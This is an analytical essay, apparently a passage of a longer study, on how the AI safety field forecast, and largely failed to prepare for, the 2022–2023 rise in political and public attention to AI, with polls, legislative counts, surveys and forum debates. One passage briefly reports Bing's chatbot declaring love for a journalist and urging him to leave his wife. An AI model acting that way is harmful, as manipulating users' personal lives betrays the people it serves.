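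Hendrycks says he then did substantially less technical work and wrote more for outsiders. His group ran a competition for short arguments about AI risk. He wrote a paper for machine learning researchers on how to analyse such risks, and another for lay readers on why natural selection might favour AIs over humans. He also began an overview of catastrophic risks and a textbook. He finished the natural selection paper months early and held it back until GPT-4 came out, so that it would appear when people were paying attention. He now thinks the paper for researchers came about a year too soon.

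He published this account only in 2023, after the surge in public attention had arrived, so it doesn't count as a dated forecast. He gives no probability, and people easily remember having expected what later happened. The competition and the paper for researchers date from 2022, which partly supports his account, but an organisation might have produced both simply to reach more people. Holding back a finished paper is better evidence, because it makes little sense unless he expected a better moment soon.

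Another participant in the thread, who worked at an AI company, had believed for at least a couple of years that alignment would "go mainstream at some point" and that the quality of the debate would then fall. This person chose to advise decision-makers privately instead of preparing for a public debate. The participant was still surprised by how fast the change came, having assumed that the community could gradually ask for stronger measures as more people were convinced. If the sudden change had been foreseeable, the participant would have wanted some "huge asks" ready.

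One commenter in the thread also defended not preparing, arguing that the economy and health care had been far more salient than AI to ordinary people for 15 years, with no sign of a sudden change, and that any plan for public outreach would have gone stale every couple of years. The commenter added that the field was tiny and that most of its computer scientists had no particular talent for persuasion. The first point repeats Alexander's forecast of no change and was just as reasonable in most years. Stale plans are a real problem too, as Hendrycks's early paper suggests, but updating a draft every two years takes less work than starting from nothing in a crisis.

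### How much more work went into forecasting capability

Far more people worked on forecasting AI capability in these years than on forecasting public attention, and they used much better methods. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, mostly by comparison with the human brain. She then estimated when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it. Her median date was around 2050, which she moved up to around 2040 in August 2022.

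Both dates are for transformative AI rather than political attention, but a reader could have combined them with the earlier illustration's assumption that politicians start paying attention five years before transformative AI. The median date for political attention would then have been around 2045 on the first estimate and 2035 on the second. A good capability forecast combined with that assumption would therefore have put political attention more than a decade away, even after the ten-year revision made three months before ChatGPT.

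In February 2021 users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first artificial general intelligence in 2036, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). To qualify, a single system had to pass a Turing test, score at least 600 on the mathematics SAT, do well on a test of language comprehension and play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The site's two most popular AI questions eventually drew thousands of individual forecasts, while the question about the AIMS poll had 31 forecasters.

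The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament on existential risks that ran from June to October 2022. The participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The project *Forecasting AI Progress* collected forecasts from 296 researchers who had presented at two leading machine learning conferences.

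In the largest surveys, both by Grace, 352 AI researchers in 2016 and about 740 in the summer of 2022 predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. The questions were worded the same way in both years, and Alexander (2023) compared the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*. No one surveyed congressional staff or political journalists in this way about when AI would reach the top of the political agenda.

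Because Grace repeated her questions, others could measure the errors in the forecasts. By Alexander's count, the 2016 group put six milestones too early and six too late. The 2022 group did much worse. AI reached nine milestones earlier than the median answer and none later, and researchers gave future dates for things AI had already done. For example, they expected that in 2027 AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, although a program had beaten top players in 2019.

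Alexander suspected that many respondents were choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable, such as six for a problem that is hard but not hopeless, whatever the current year. The typical predicted date moved back by three years over the six years between the surveys. The wording of the questions also affected the answers. In 2016, researchers gave 2020 as the year when AI would have a 50% chance of a certain image-sorting ability, but when Grace asked for the chance by 2026, the answer was also 50%.

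More effort therefore didn't guarantee accurate dates, and a survey about political attention might have been just as wrong. But it would have required someone to define attention and left numbers to learn from. Grace's repeated questions, for example, showed that experts had been predicting dates that were too late. Alexander's remark about the public imagination is the only forecast of attention from these years that its author graded on a date fixed in advance, and he had no data to grade it with.

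In the 2016 capability survey, the median researcher expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023. AI that can do homework is a problem for teachers and parents even if it is far from human-level intelligence. Someone could have used this forecast to predict a public argument about AI in schools around 2023, and perhaps some interest from politicians, but nobody seems to have done so.

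By the summer of 2022, that opportunity had become harder to see because the median date for the essay had slipped to 2025. The median date for giving good answers to questions with no single correct answer was 2032. Alexander's judges later ruled that ChatGPT had reached that milestone about three months after the survey closed.

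## November 2022 to November 2023: how attention rose

OpenAI quietly released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) offered the chatbot as a free "research preview" to collect feedback and warned that it sometimes gave wrong answers that sounded right. Eleven months later, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, and within days governments met in England to discuss the dangers of the most advanced systems.

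### From a chatbot to a summit

In early February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. On February 16 the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose described a long conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. A former congressional staffer, writing for IDDP (2024), an institute at George Washington University, recalls being "unprepared for what happened just weeks later" even after watching demonstrations of AI gadgets in Las Vegas that January.

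On March 8, committees in both the House and the Senate held hearings on AI. The Senate witnesses included Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, who by then ran the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation.

OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model than its predecessors, on March 14, 2023. About two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hundreds of people in AI and technology signed it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, signed on March 29, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the research institute he founded.

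Two Senate panels held hearings on AI on May 16, which the law firm Gibson Dunn summarised for clients in *Oversight of AI* (2023). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. The Homeland Security committee discussed the government's use of AI.

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks's nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio, Altman, and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

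Governments then acted fairly quickly, and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gives the main dates:

- **July 21.** Seven companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection) made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test their systems before release, share information about risks, and disclose when content was AI-generated.
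- **October 30.** Biden signed the executive order, which covered safety and security as well as privacy, civil rights and competition.
- **November 1.** The British government opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on AI safety.
- **November 2.** Britain announced an AI Safety Institute to study and test advanced systems.

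### Elite attention

Most of the available counts of legislative activity come from Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* gives the figures for 2021, and the 2024 edition gives the rest.

| Measure | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related bills proposed in the US Congress | 134 | 88 | 181 |
| AI-related bills Congress passed | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| AI-related bills proposed in US states | – | 61 | 150 |
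| Mentions of AI in 80 national legislatures | – | 1,247 | 2,175 |
| AI-related laws passed in 128 countries | – | 39 | 28 |

The number of AI bills in Congress doubled between 2022 and 2023, and Stanford HAI thinks this was probably a response to growing awareness of systems such as ChatGPT. But members usually introduce more bills in the first year of a two-year Congress than in the second, so it is better to compare 2023 with 2021, the first year of the previous Congress. The number of bills rose by only 35% between those two years.

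The number of AI bills was also growing before ChatGPT. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted 173 pieces of legislation in the 2019–2020 Congress that focused on AI or contained language about it. The next Congress had 222, with 134 in its first year and 88 in its second. At the same growth rate and with the same split between years, 2023 would have had about 134 × 222/173 = 172 bills. The actual number was 181. The estimate of 172 is rough because it relies on a single earlier increase and because the 173 came from Bloomberg Government, which may have counted differently. Still, these totals alone give little reason to think that anything unusual happened in November 2022.

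Mentions of AI in national legislatures are better evidence of a change in trend because they had been falling. They fell from 1,547 in 2021 to 1,340 in 2022, according to Burges Salmon, a law firm that summarised the 2023 edition of the index. The next edition reported a 74% rise in 2023. If the two editions are comparable, British mentions rose from 146 to 405 and American mentions from 138 to 240.

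Mentions of AI fairly clearly rose from 2022 to 2023, but the size of the increase depends on which edition of Stanford HAI's index one uses. One edition gives a total of 1,340 for 2022, and the next gives 1,247. A later edition gives only 1,557 for 2023, in 75 countries.

Counts of state bills disagree even more. In the AI Index, the number of bills grew about two and a half times. *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, counted 191 bills by that autumn and a 440% increase, which implies only about 35 in 2022. The totals evidently depend heavily on what counts as an AI bill. The AI Index's count for 2022, for example, includes a spending bill that gives a childcare centre money for an "artificial intelligence mixed-reality classroom".

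*Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, covers 28 AI hearings held in 2023. The group didn't count the 2022 hearings for comparison, but in August 2023 Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* (2023) described a flurry of hearings and briefings since May. Senator Todd Young, a member of a new bipartisan group on AI, said its members were "visiting hundreds of people".

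Lawmakers discussed many subjects besides catastrophic risk. Chamber of Progress found that Republicans were far more likely to bring up competition with China, and Democrats to bring up discrimination, misinformation and labour. Early in the year, lawmakers played faked audio clips and talked about a new federal agency. By December, according to Chamber of Progress, they had mostly turned to specific harms in particular industries. The group's partners include technology companies, so it has an interest in describing the change that way.

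Altman's hearing began a series of six that continued into 2024. According to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), 21 people gave 15 hours of testimony, and two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes. The bills that Stanford HAI picked out as notable in 2023 were similarly varied, covering military cybersecurity, training for federal managers, jobs, deceptive political advertisements and AI's possible use in making biological weapons.

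*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct before-and-after comparison. Elected county, city and township officials answered the same questions in spring 2022 (524 people) and in May and June 2023 (504 people). The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, with increases from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

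These are changes in opinion rather than attention. When Hatz and colleagues asked officials about their own work, 57% thought it unlikely that they would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years. Many politicians had evidently come to support regulation that they did not expect to write themselves.

### Public concern

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023. In the August 2023 survey of 11,201 adults, only 10% were more excited (Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*).

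A 14-point rise in eight months is far too big to be chance in samples this large. All of it came after ChatGPT's release, since Pew ran the December survey about two weeks later. Concern in that survey was practically the same as a year earlier, so either the launch didn't worry people or most hadn't heard about it yet.

The share of people who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December to 33% in August, but this doesn't by itself explain the rise in concern. In December, 31% of those people were more concerned than excited, compared with 39% of people who had heard "a little". If some people had moved from the second group to the first and adopted its views, overall concern would have fallen slightly. Instead, concern rose to 47% among those who had heard a lot and to 58% among those who had heard a little, so what people heard about AI in 2023 was more worrying than what they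 had heard before.

Someone worried about privacy or jobs would give the same answer to Pew's question as someone worried about human survival. Two other polls asked about survival directly. In late January 2023, Monmouth University asked 805 American adults by telephone how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race", and 55% were very or somewhat worried. In early April, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned.

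The two polls differ too much in wording and method for the lower figure in April to show that people had calmed down. A threat "eventually" is easier to agree with than the end of the human race, and telephone and online polls often give different results. The Monmouth poll is more informative because it came before GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement. More than half of Americans already said they were worried about human survival, so the experts' later warnings can't have created that worry, though they may have strengthened it.

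### Voter priority

Hardly anyone considered AI the country's main problem. In September and October 2022, nobody in Gallup's samples gave an answer in the category nearest to AI, "Advancement of computers/technology". From March to September 2023, less than 0.5% of respondents gave one each month (Gallup).

In Gallup's poll of April 3 to 25, 2023, just after the release of GPT-4 and the pause letter, about two of 1,013 people (0.2%) named computers or technology as the most important problem facing the country. Nobody named it in October or November, the months of Biden's order and the Bletchley summit. The category first reached 1%, after rounding, in March 2024, when about seven of 1,016 people named it (Gallup).

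Answers to Gallup's question can change quickly in response to news. Between the March and April 2023 polls, a shooter killed six people at a school in Nashville, and the Future of Life Institute published its letter. The share of Americans who named guns as the main problem rose from 1% to 7%, while the share who named technology stayed below half a percent. By June, the share who named guns had fallen to 2%.

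The three measures moved very differently over the year. Heads of government gave AI more time than ever before, and public concern rose by more than a third on Pew's measure, but AI's priority among voters barely rose above zero.

### Was it the product?

ChatGPT is the obvious candidate for the trigger of the rise in attention, since it came first, but OpenAI had adapted it from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. The trade publication AIwire (2022) reported at the time that GPT-3.5 was a series of models for different tasks, and that OpenAI hadn't announced it before. Developers had already been paying to use some of these models for months.

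To turn the model into a chatbot, OpenAI first had human trainers write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and trained the model to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model that scored answers, and adjusted the chatbot to get higher scores. It had already used nearly the same method on InstructGPT, an earlier model that followed written instructions. OpenAI then put the chatbot on a free website where anyone could type a question.

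Political attention rose after the public got access to these models. Developers had had access since the spring of 2022, so attention should have started to rise then if it responded directly to what AI could do. The new abilities were therefore not enough to raise attention until millions of people could see them for themselves.

Capability still mattered. The extra training made the model better at following a conversation, which is a real improvement in ability for an ordinary user. A free website built on a much weaker model would probably have bored people within a week. The most reasonable reading is that the technology determined the earliest date at which a chatbot could impress the public, and OpenAI chose when to release one after that. It could have released a similar product some months earlier, or waited for GPT-4.

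The hearings of March 8 are the best evidence that ChatGPT drew political attention on its own, because they came before GPT-4's official release and before either of the experts' letters. In the account for IDDP, the former staffer also dates the change in Washington to February. Altman's hearing came five and a half months after ChatGPT's release, but a new Congress had started work only in January and its committees needed time to organise.

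### The stronger model and the letters

GPT-4's effect on attention is harder to assess. Its official release came nine weeks before Altman's hearing, so the timing fits. But on the day of the release, Microsoft confirmed that Bing's chatbot had already been running on GPT-4. This means the February conversation that unsettled Roose was with GPT-4, a month before its official release. The February reaction attributed to "the product" was therefore partly a reaction to GPT-4.

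The extinction statement can't have caused Altman's hearing, because it came out two weeks later. The pause letter came out seven weeks before the hearing, early enough to have influenced it. But the letter itself depended on earlier events. It used GPT-4 as the limit for what laboratories should train, and journalists covered it after their readers had spent four months trying out ChatGPT.

Experts had also warned the public before, with much less effect. Hawking, Musk and Gates had all voiced fears about advanced AI by 2015, and Congress did not hold a year of hearings in response. The Future of Life Institute also had a modest audience, with just over 25,000 newsletter subscribers when it announced the letter (Akhil (2023), in *Pause Giant AI Experiments!*). Warnings without an impressive product had already failed to produce a surge in attention. Nobody can observe whether a product without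 warnings would have produced one, because the pause letter followed ChatGPT so soon.

The letters better explain what governments talked about. Using a chatbot to write emails doesn't naturally lead people to conclude that their government should hold a summit on catastrophic risk. Britain announced its summit on June 7, eight days after the extinction statement, and many of the statement's signers ran the companies that the summit would discuss. British officials had probably started work before the statement, since that is very little time to plan an international meeting. But the statement made the subject much easier to defend in public, because the makers of the technology had put its risks on a level with nuclear war.

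### Earlier groundwork

Funded organisations had been preparing for years, so their work can't explain why attention rose in early 2023 and not in 2021. It could still have affected how officials responded once they were interested. For example, Open Philanthropy had wanted CSET to give officials someone to ask, and Matheny was one of the people a Senate committee called to appear on March 8 when it needed advice on AI.

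The groundwork also overlaps with the other explanations. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, had received money from Open Philanthropy. The data are connected too, because Open Philanthropy, Google and OpenAI are listed among the AI Index's supporting partners (Stanford HAI). These ties don't make the counts wrong, but they show that the field was small and closely connected.

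Funded experts also competed with many others for senators' attention. If senators were meeting hundreds of people, as Young said, then they also heard from company lobbyists, academics and civil rights groups. A list of who attended wouldn't show whose advice senators took. The executive order covered many subjects, from competition to civil rights, which suggests that many groups got something they wanted.

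Congress may also have had room for a new subject. The former staffer recalls that people had put an "incredible amount of advocacy" into bills on data protection and competition, but by January 2023 had little hope of progress on either. Staff who had spent years on technology policy were then free to work on AI. In Kingdon's terms, the political stream was favourable for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

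### What the dates can't separate

ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two public warnings from experts, including the pause letter, all appeared between November 30, 2022 and May 30, 2023. Most of the measurements are too far apart to separate the effects of these events. The AI Index counts bills by year, so its 2023 total doesn't distinguish a bill from January from one in December. Pew asked its question in December 2022 and again in August 2023, so a change between the two surveys could reflect any of these events. If Pew had asked every month, a jump in January would have suggested ChatGPT as the cause, and a jump in April would have suggested GPT-4 or the pause letter, without showing which.

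The survey of local officials has the same problem. Its second round took place in May and June 2023, a year after the first and during the weeks of Altman's hearing and the extinction statement. Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences in that period, although many analysts credit ChatGPT with the surge in regulation.

Each event also made the next one more likely. ChatGPT's success pushed Microsoft and Google to release chatbots quickly, and the pause letter criticised "an out-of-control race" between laboratories. If ChatGPT led to the race, and the race led to the letter, then dividing the credit between the product and the letter makes little sense. To predict the surge, a forecaster in 2022 would have needed to foresee the first event and realise that the others would follow within months.

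## How the forecasts compare with the events of 2023

This table compares the main forecasts from 2013 to 2022 with what happened in 2023. A dash means the forecaster said nothing about that level of salience.

| Forecast | Kind | Expected trigger | Expected timing | Elite attention | Public concern | Voter priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2013 | Capability-tied | Broadly human-level AI clearly on its way | Perhaps years before it arrives | Too soon to tell | – | – |
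| Dai, 2013 | Capability-tied | AI about to escape control | The last minute | Came earlier | – | – |
| Sinick, 2013 | Undated trend | None | Gradual growth | Right, but vague | Right, but vague | – |
| Open Philanthropy, 2015 | Capability-tied | Risks becoming imminent and comprehensible | Probably decades away | Came earlier | – | – |
| Karnofsky, 2016 | Capability-tied | Transformative AI very close | At least a 10% chance by 2036 | Too soon to tell | Too soon to tell | – |
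| Yudkowsky, 2017 | Trigger | No real alarm, though a film might cause panic | Never before AGI | Rose without an alarm that everyone accepted | Rose without a film | – |
| Alexander, 2018 | Dated | None | No change by February 2023 | – | Right by a few weeks | – |
| Open Philanthropy on CSET, 2019 | Capability-tied | Continued fast progress | The coming years | Right | – | – |
| Kokotajlo, 2020 | Trigger | An AI failure that converts half of the sceptics | Unlikely to happen | Rose without one | – | – |
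| Grace, 2021 | Trigger | Respected people voicing concern | Gradual, no date | Partly right | Partly right | – |
| Muehlhauser, 2021 | Dated | None | "Crunch time" starts between 2025 and 2060 | Too vague to score | – | – |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Dated | Commercial hype, then AI propaganda | Hype in 2023, politics in 2024 | Came about a year earlier | Right year for the hype | – |
| Hendrycks, 2022 (told in 2023) | Capability-tied | AI that threatens Google's search business | 2023 | Right | Right | – |
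| Hobbhahn, December 2022 | Dated | A series of AI accidents | The 2020s and 2030s | Came earlier, without accidents | Broadly right | Right for 2023 |

### Did anyone forecast attention separately?

Alexander predicted that advanced AI would become a mainstream political issue, and he set a date for checking his prediction. Sinick and Grace also predicted this, but neither said how fast attention would grow. Few people made this prediction, although the field had argued about AI timelines for years.

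Only Hobbhahn made a forecast about voters, so the column for them is almost empty. He was right that voters wouldn't make AI a priority, but he concluded from this that the long-term risks would rarely reach legislators. In 2023 those risks reached heads of government, even though almost nobody named AI in Gallup's polls.

Nobody can score Christiano's or Karnofsky's forecast yet, because both tied political attention to a technology that hadn't arrived by 2023. Christiano was roughly right if AI that competes broadly with humans arrives in 2028, about five years after governments took an interest, and wrong if it arrives in 2045, 22 years after. If it arrives in 2028, anyone who had combined his view with Cotra's median date of around 2040 would still have expected political attention far too late, because they were wrong about when the AI would arrive rather than about how governments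 would respond to it.

Hendrycks did best on timing, but his forecast is the only one in the table that comes from memory.

### How far the experts' dates moved

If officials took up AI because experts had come to expect very powerful AI soon, the experts' forecasts should have shifted a lot at about the same time. AI Impacts ran its large survey of researchers in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023, when 2,778 people from a wider range of conferences and journals answered. Both surveys can be compared with the legislative counts for the same years.

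| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years earlier |
| Expected dates of 32 milestones | – | – | 1 year earlier on average |
| Mentions of AI in 80 national legislatures | 1,247 | 2,175 | Up 74% |
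| AI-related bills proposed in the US Congress | 88 | 181 | Up 106% (35% on 2021) |

The date shifted by thirteen years in 15 months, after moving by only one year, from 2061 to 2060, between 2016 and 2022. So forecasts and attention both jumped in 2023, and a defender of the capability-tied model could consider that enough support for it.

But the new date, 2047, was still 24 years away. If the yearly chance of such AI is constant, moving the date for a 50% chance from 2060 to 2047 raises the chance of getting it within five years from about 9% (1 − 0.5^(5/38)) to about 13% (1 − 0.5^(5/24)). A minister who would hold a summit over a 13% chance of something this large should probably have been worried at 9% too. If politicians start paying attention five years ahead, as assumed earlier, the median date for attention only moves from 2055 to 2042.

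The capability-tied model doesn't fit the years before 2022 well either, because the number of AI bills in Congress was already growing while the date experts forecast hardly moved.

This is a weak test, though, because the second survey took place after the hearings, the pause letter and the extinction statement, and the researchers had been using ChatGPT. The same products may have influenced both the forecasts and the politicians. The size of the shift also depends greatly on the question, since the two questions about full automation describe nearly the same thing but got answers 69 years apart in 2023.

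Politicians don't read surveys of machine learning researchers. A senator who had never thought about AGI might have decided after ten minutes with a chatbot that AGI was coming soon. Political attention would then have followed how capable politicians thought AI was, which surveys of experts don't measure. Testing this would have required asking officials for their own timelines before and after ChatGPT's release.

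### Why was nobody ready?

In July 2023 a LessWrong user called Ras1513, who had read the site for at least ten years, asked why the people working on alignment had been so unprepared when the world started listening, and why there were no "battle plans in the basement of the pentagon". Ras1513 imagined an effort alongside the technical research, from about 2010 to 2020, with media training, policy advocates, answers to common objections, and material for every level of education.

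Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, was almost certainly the participant who had expected alignment to "go mainstream" but was surprised by how suddenly it did. The participant was answering a comment that used Shah's career as an example, and offered to add "my thinking in particular". The speed was what mattered for planning, because someone who expects to ask for a little more each year has no reason to keep a list of drastic requests ready.

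Several people blamed the old belief in a sudden takeoff. One recalled that until a few years earlier, most of the field had pictured somebody building AGI in a metaphorical basement, and that before ChatGPT it wasn't clear that the public or regulators would care about AI well before AGI was built. Another remembered that people in the early 2000s thought insight mattered far more than resources, so they usually imagined the inventor of AGI as one bright person. Ras1513 hadn't known this, and agreed that public policy makes little sense "if basement guy is the primary actor".

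Someone else doubted that belief in a sudden takeoff was the main reason for the lack of political plans, because it was no longer clear that most of the field held that belief. That seems right, since Open Philanthropy's circle expected something more gradual and the foundation still didn't forecast when politicians would take an interest. Belief in a sudden takeoff explains MIRI's lack of political plans much better than it explains Open Philanthropy's.

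A volunteer who had spent two and a half years organising a website that explains AI safety wrote that the field's thinkers had very little faith in public debate and had sometimes discouraged others from trying to reach the public. In mid-2022, a contest for short arguments about AI risk was very controversial on LessWrong because it seemed too much like political advocacy. One of the contest's organisers said LessWrong's norms had a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to do outreach, but admitted that nearly all the entries were bad.

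Not everyone had shared this distrust. In another discussion, a researcher who left MIRI around 2017 recalled telling colleagues for years that ordinary people easily understood the danger, based on conversations with Uber drivers and strangers at parties. That is a small sample, but the Monmouth poll of January 2023 suggests that these people were fairly typical.

A more mundane explanation is that hardly anyone was available to do the work. A researcher from the Future of Humanity Institute described a discussion there in about 2019 about the hostility between people working on AI ethics and people working on AI safety. The researcher had guessed that the quarrel had a decent chance of exploding "when AI worries go mainstream", and suggested that each side visit the other's conferences and write papers in the other's language, but nobody had time. According to the researcher, the institute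 had dozens of topics that each deserved a whole organisation, but each got about a fifth of one junior person's working week.

This is a small salience forecast, although the researcher did not report it until 2023. It presupposes that worries about AI will go mainstream and concerns what will go wrong when they do. The institute could evidently think about politics in this way without predicting a date, and this thinking led to specific proposals, but not to anyone carrying them out.

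Another participant thought people in the field had nothing to tell the public, since nobody had a good plan for dealing with the risk. Ras1513 replied that they could still do something useful without knowing the perfect thing to do. For example, a think tank in Washington could have been ready to push for rules on large training runs, which might at least have given them more time.

People were already working on AI policy in Washington. One participant, who had worked there for about a year and a half, knew 10 to 20 of them well and had met perhaps a hundred more, most of whom had started before 2022. They had ordinary jobs at think tanks and in government and rarely read LessWrong. They tended to put the chance of extinction at 0.5% to 10%, while estimates of 30% or more were common on the site. Ras1513 found this encouraging. But another participant, looking from outside, had the impression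 that these people hadn't planned much for a sudden change in what politicians would listen to, and nobody in the thread described such a plan.

One person rejected the question altogether. Within months of the collapse of FTX, whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism, top researchers had signed public statements, newspapers were sympathetic, and Britain was spending millions on AI safety. This person credited 20 years of groundwork for this. The researcher from the Future of Humanity Institute similarly thought that people at the United Nations had saner views on AI because some had read *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the institute's Toby Ord. Such groundwork can explain why respectable people were ready to sign a statement, but not the timing of the surge.

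*Our current big stupid* complains, much as Ras1513 did, that the field failed to prepare for 40% of people agreeing with it. A commenter replied that someone who thinks disaster is 99% likely if they work on alignment, and 95% likely if they campaign for a ban on AI, should campaign, because that raises the chance of survival from 1% to 5%. But someone who thinks alignment research would reduce the risk to 10% should keep doing research. On this view, people neglected politics because they were fairly hopeful about research. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had been about 98% pessimistic well before the surge and had published an essay to that effect in June 2022, so hope about research can't explain why he neglected politics.

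### Hindsight and cheap insurance

One reader complained of "massive hindsight bias" in the thread, arguing that the field could have prepared for many other outcomes that never happened. Ras1513 accepted the criticism and edited the question to say so.

The complaint is a fair defence of anyone who didn't predict a surge in early 2023, but a weaker defence of having almost nothing ready, because some preparation was very cheap. A participant who was writing a book on AI safety suggested that a large donor should have spent up to $1 million several years earlier on five to ten accessible books about AI, biological risks and similar subjects. That is about 0.3% of the $330 million that Open Philanthropy had given to AI risk by 2023. In the earlier illustration, a trigger had a 34% chance of producing attention within eight years. At those odds, a donor could justify spending $1 million without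 predicting the year, as long as having the books ready when attention came was worth more than about $3 million.

Some forecasts were no more careful after the surge. One participant in the thread wrote that a candidate would "almost certainly" seize on AI in the 2024 presidential election, and that it might become one of the central issues.

### Would speaking up earlier have worked?

In late 2023, Oliver Habryka and OliviaJ discussed in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* whether the field's caution had delayed political attention to AI. Habryka runs LessWrong, and OliviaJ had moved to Washington to work on AI policy.

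Habryka said that for about five years the governance specialists had been the loudest in asking everyone else to say less about extinction in public and to avoid the media. After FTX collapsed, people got fed up with this advice and ignored it. They published the pause letter and the extinction statement, which in his view were what moved policy. He guessed that they could have done this at least a year earlier, and thought there was a decent chance it would have worked even in 2015, when Musk and Gates were already talking about the danger.

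He also gave the opposite account, that everything depended on ChatGPT and GPT-4 and anyone who had raised the subject earlier would have been ridiculed. OliviaJ leaned toward this view. She doubted that people could have talked loudly about extinction before ChatGPT without the backlash they feared, and had heard second-hand of a congressional office that took someone less seriously for bringing it up. The story hadn't changed her mind much, because she already assumed that most people would find the idea weird. She thought the important question was whether raising it anyway makes people more likely to act later.

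Both could cite 2015 as evidence. That year's warnings didn't persuade Congress to act, but nobody followed them with a campaign, so what a campaign could have achieved is unknown.

An OpenAI employee who commented on *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* suggested, as a rule of thumb, that the more seriously people take AGI, the more seriously they take AI risk. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, began to worry more once they thought AGI was a real prospect. If the rule holds for politicians, the wave of interest in regulation probably wasn't possible until ChatGPT gave them a reason to take AGI seriously. The employee still thought that people in Washington had been too slow to speak up after ChatGPT came out.

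Even some supporters of the pause letter gave OpenAI's products much of the credit. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), written by an early signatory who argued for the letter, praises OpenAI for releasing products that were helpful but visibly fallible, because this made the public debate less abstract. OpenAI gave a similar justification in early 2023, writing that gradual releases give policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening and to put regulation in place. One sceptic suspected that this was a rationalisation. The statement came out after ChatGPT, so it doesn't settle whether anyone at the company had expected a free chatbot to get Congress's attention.

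### The funder looks back

Open Philanthropy has published little about whether it misjudged the timing of political attention. Its retrospective statements are mostly about other things, such as capability forecasts and spending. Berger and Oehlsen recalled that the 2016 estimate of transformative AI had felt bold, and in its review of 2024 the foundation said it had been too slow to expand its spending on technical safety research.

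The foundation's funding of advocacy was the nearest it came to a change of view on politics. It had been more cautious in 2016. After the surge, a staff member answering questions online about advocacy said the foundation had funded policy work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and by the policy writer Sam Hammond. It chose them because both understood the technical problems and had a good record of explaining policy ideas to the people who mattered. The staff member didn't know in detail how the work was going.

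The foundation could reasonably reply that it never needed a date, since Matheny was available when the Senate wanted advice. But without a date to work toward, nobody had written the big requests that Shah wished for. A funder that had seen even a 30% chance of a surge before 2025 might have paid a few people to write some.

### "The assumption of an inattentive humanity"

The broadest reassessment appeared on November 1, 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened and two days after Biden signed his executive order. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that many stories about AI disaster had tacitly assumed that people would not pay attention to the risk. He called this "the assumption of an inattentive humanity" and thought there were now clear signs that it was false.

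His examples were Yudkowsky's basement scenario, the fire alarm essay and Hobbhahn's forgotten pathogen attack. He thought events had strengthened Schubert's reply to Hobbhahn. Governments had reacted strongly while AI was still relatively harmless and its economic effects were tiny, so he found it hard to believe that they would barely react to an AI-designed virus. He also thought the timing showed that language models, rather than a special push from effective altruists, had prompted most of the reaction.

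Barnett expected governments to keep regulating AI, with stricter and broader rules as it became more capable. He argued that people think ahead, often listen to experts, and would naturally care about preventing AI from killing everyone. He also expected AI to improve continuously over years, which would give researchers time to demonstrate how it fails.

This is close to the "argument for hope" that Muehlhauser wrote out in 2013, in which visible signals lead elites to take safety measures and the measures work. The events of 2023 are good evidence for the early part of that argument, but they provide very little evidence about whether the measures work, because hardly any existed yet.

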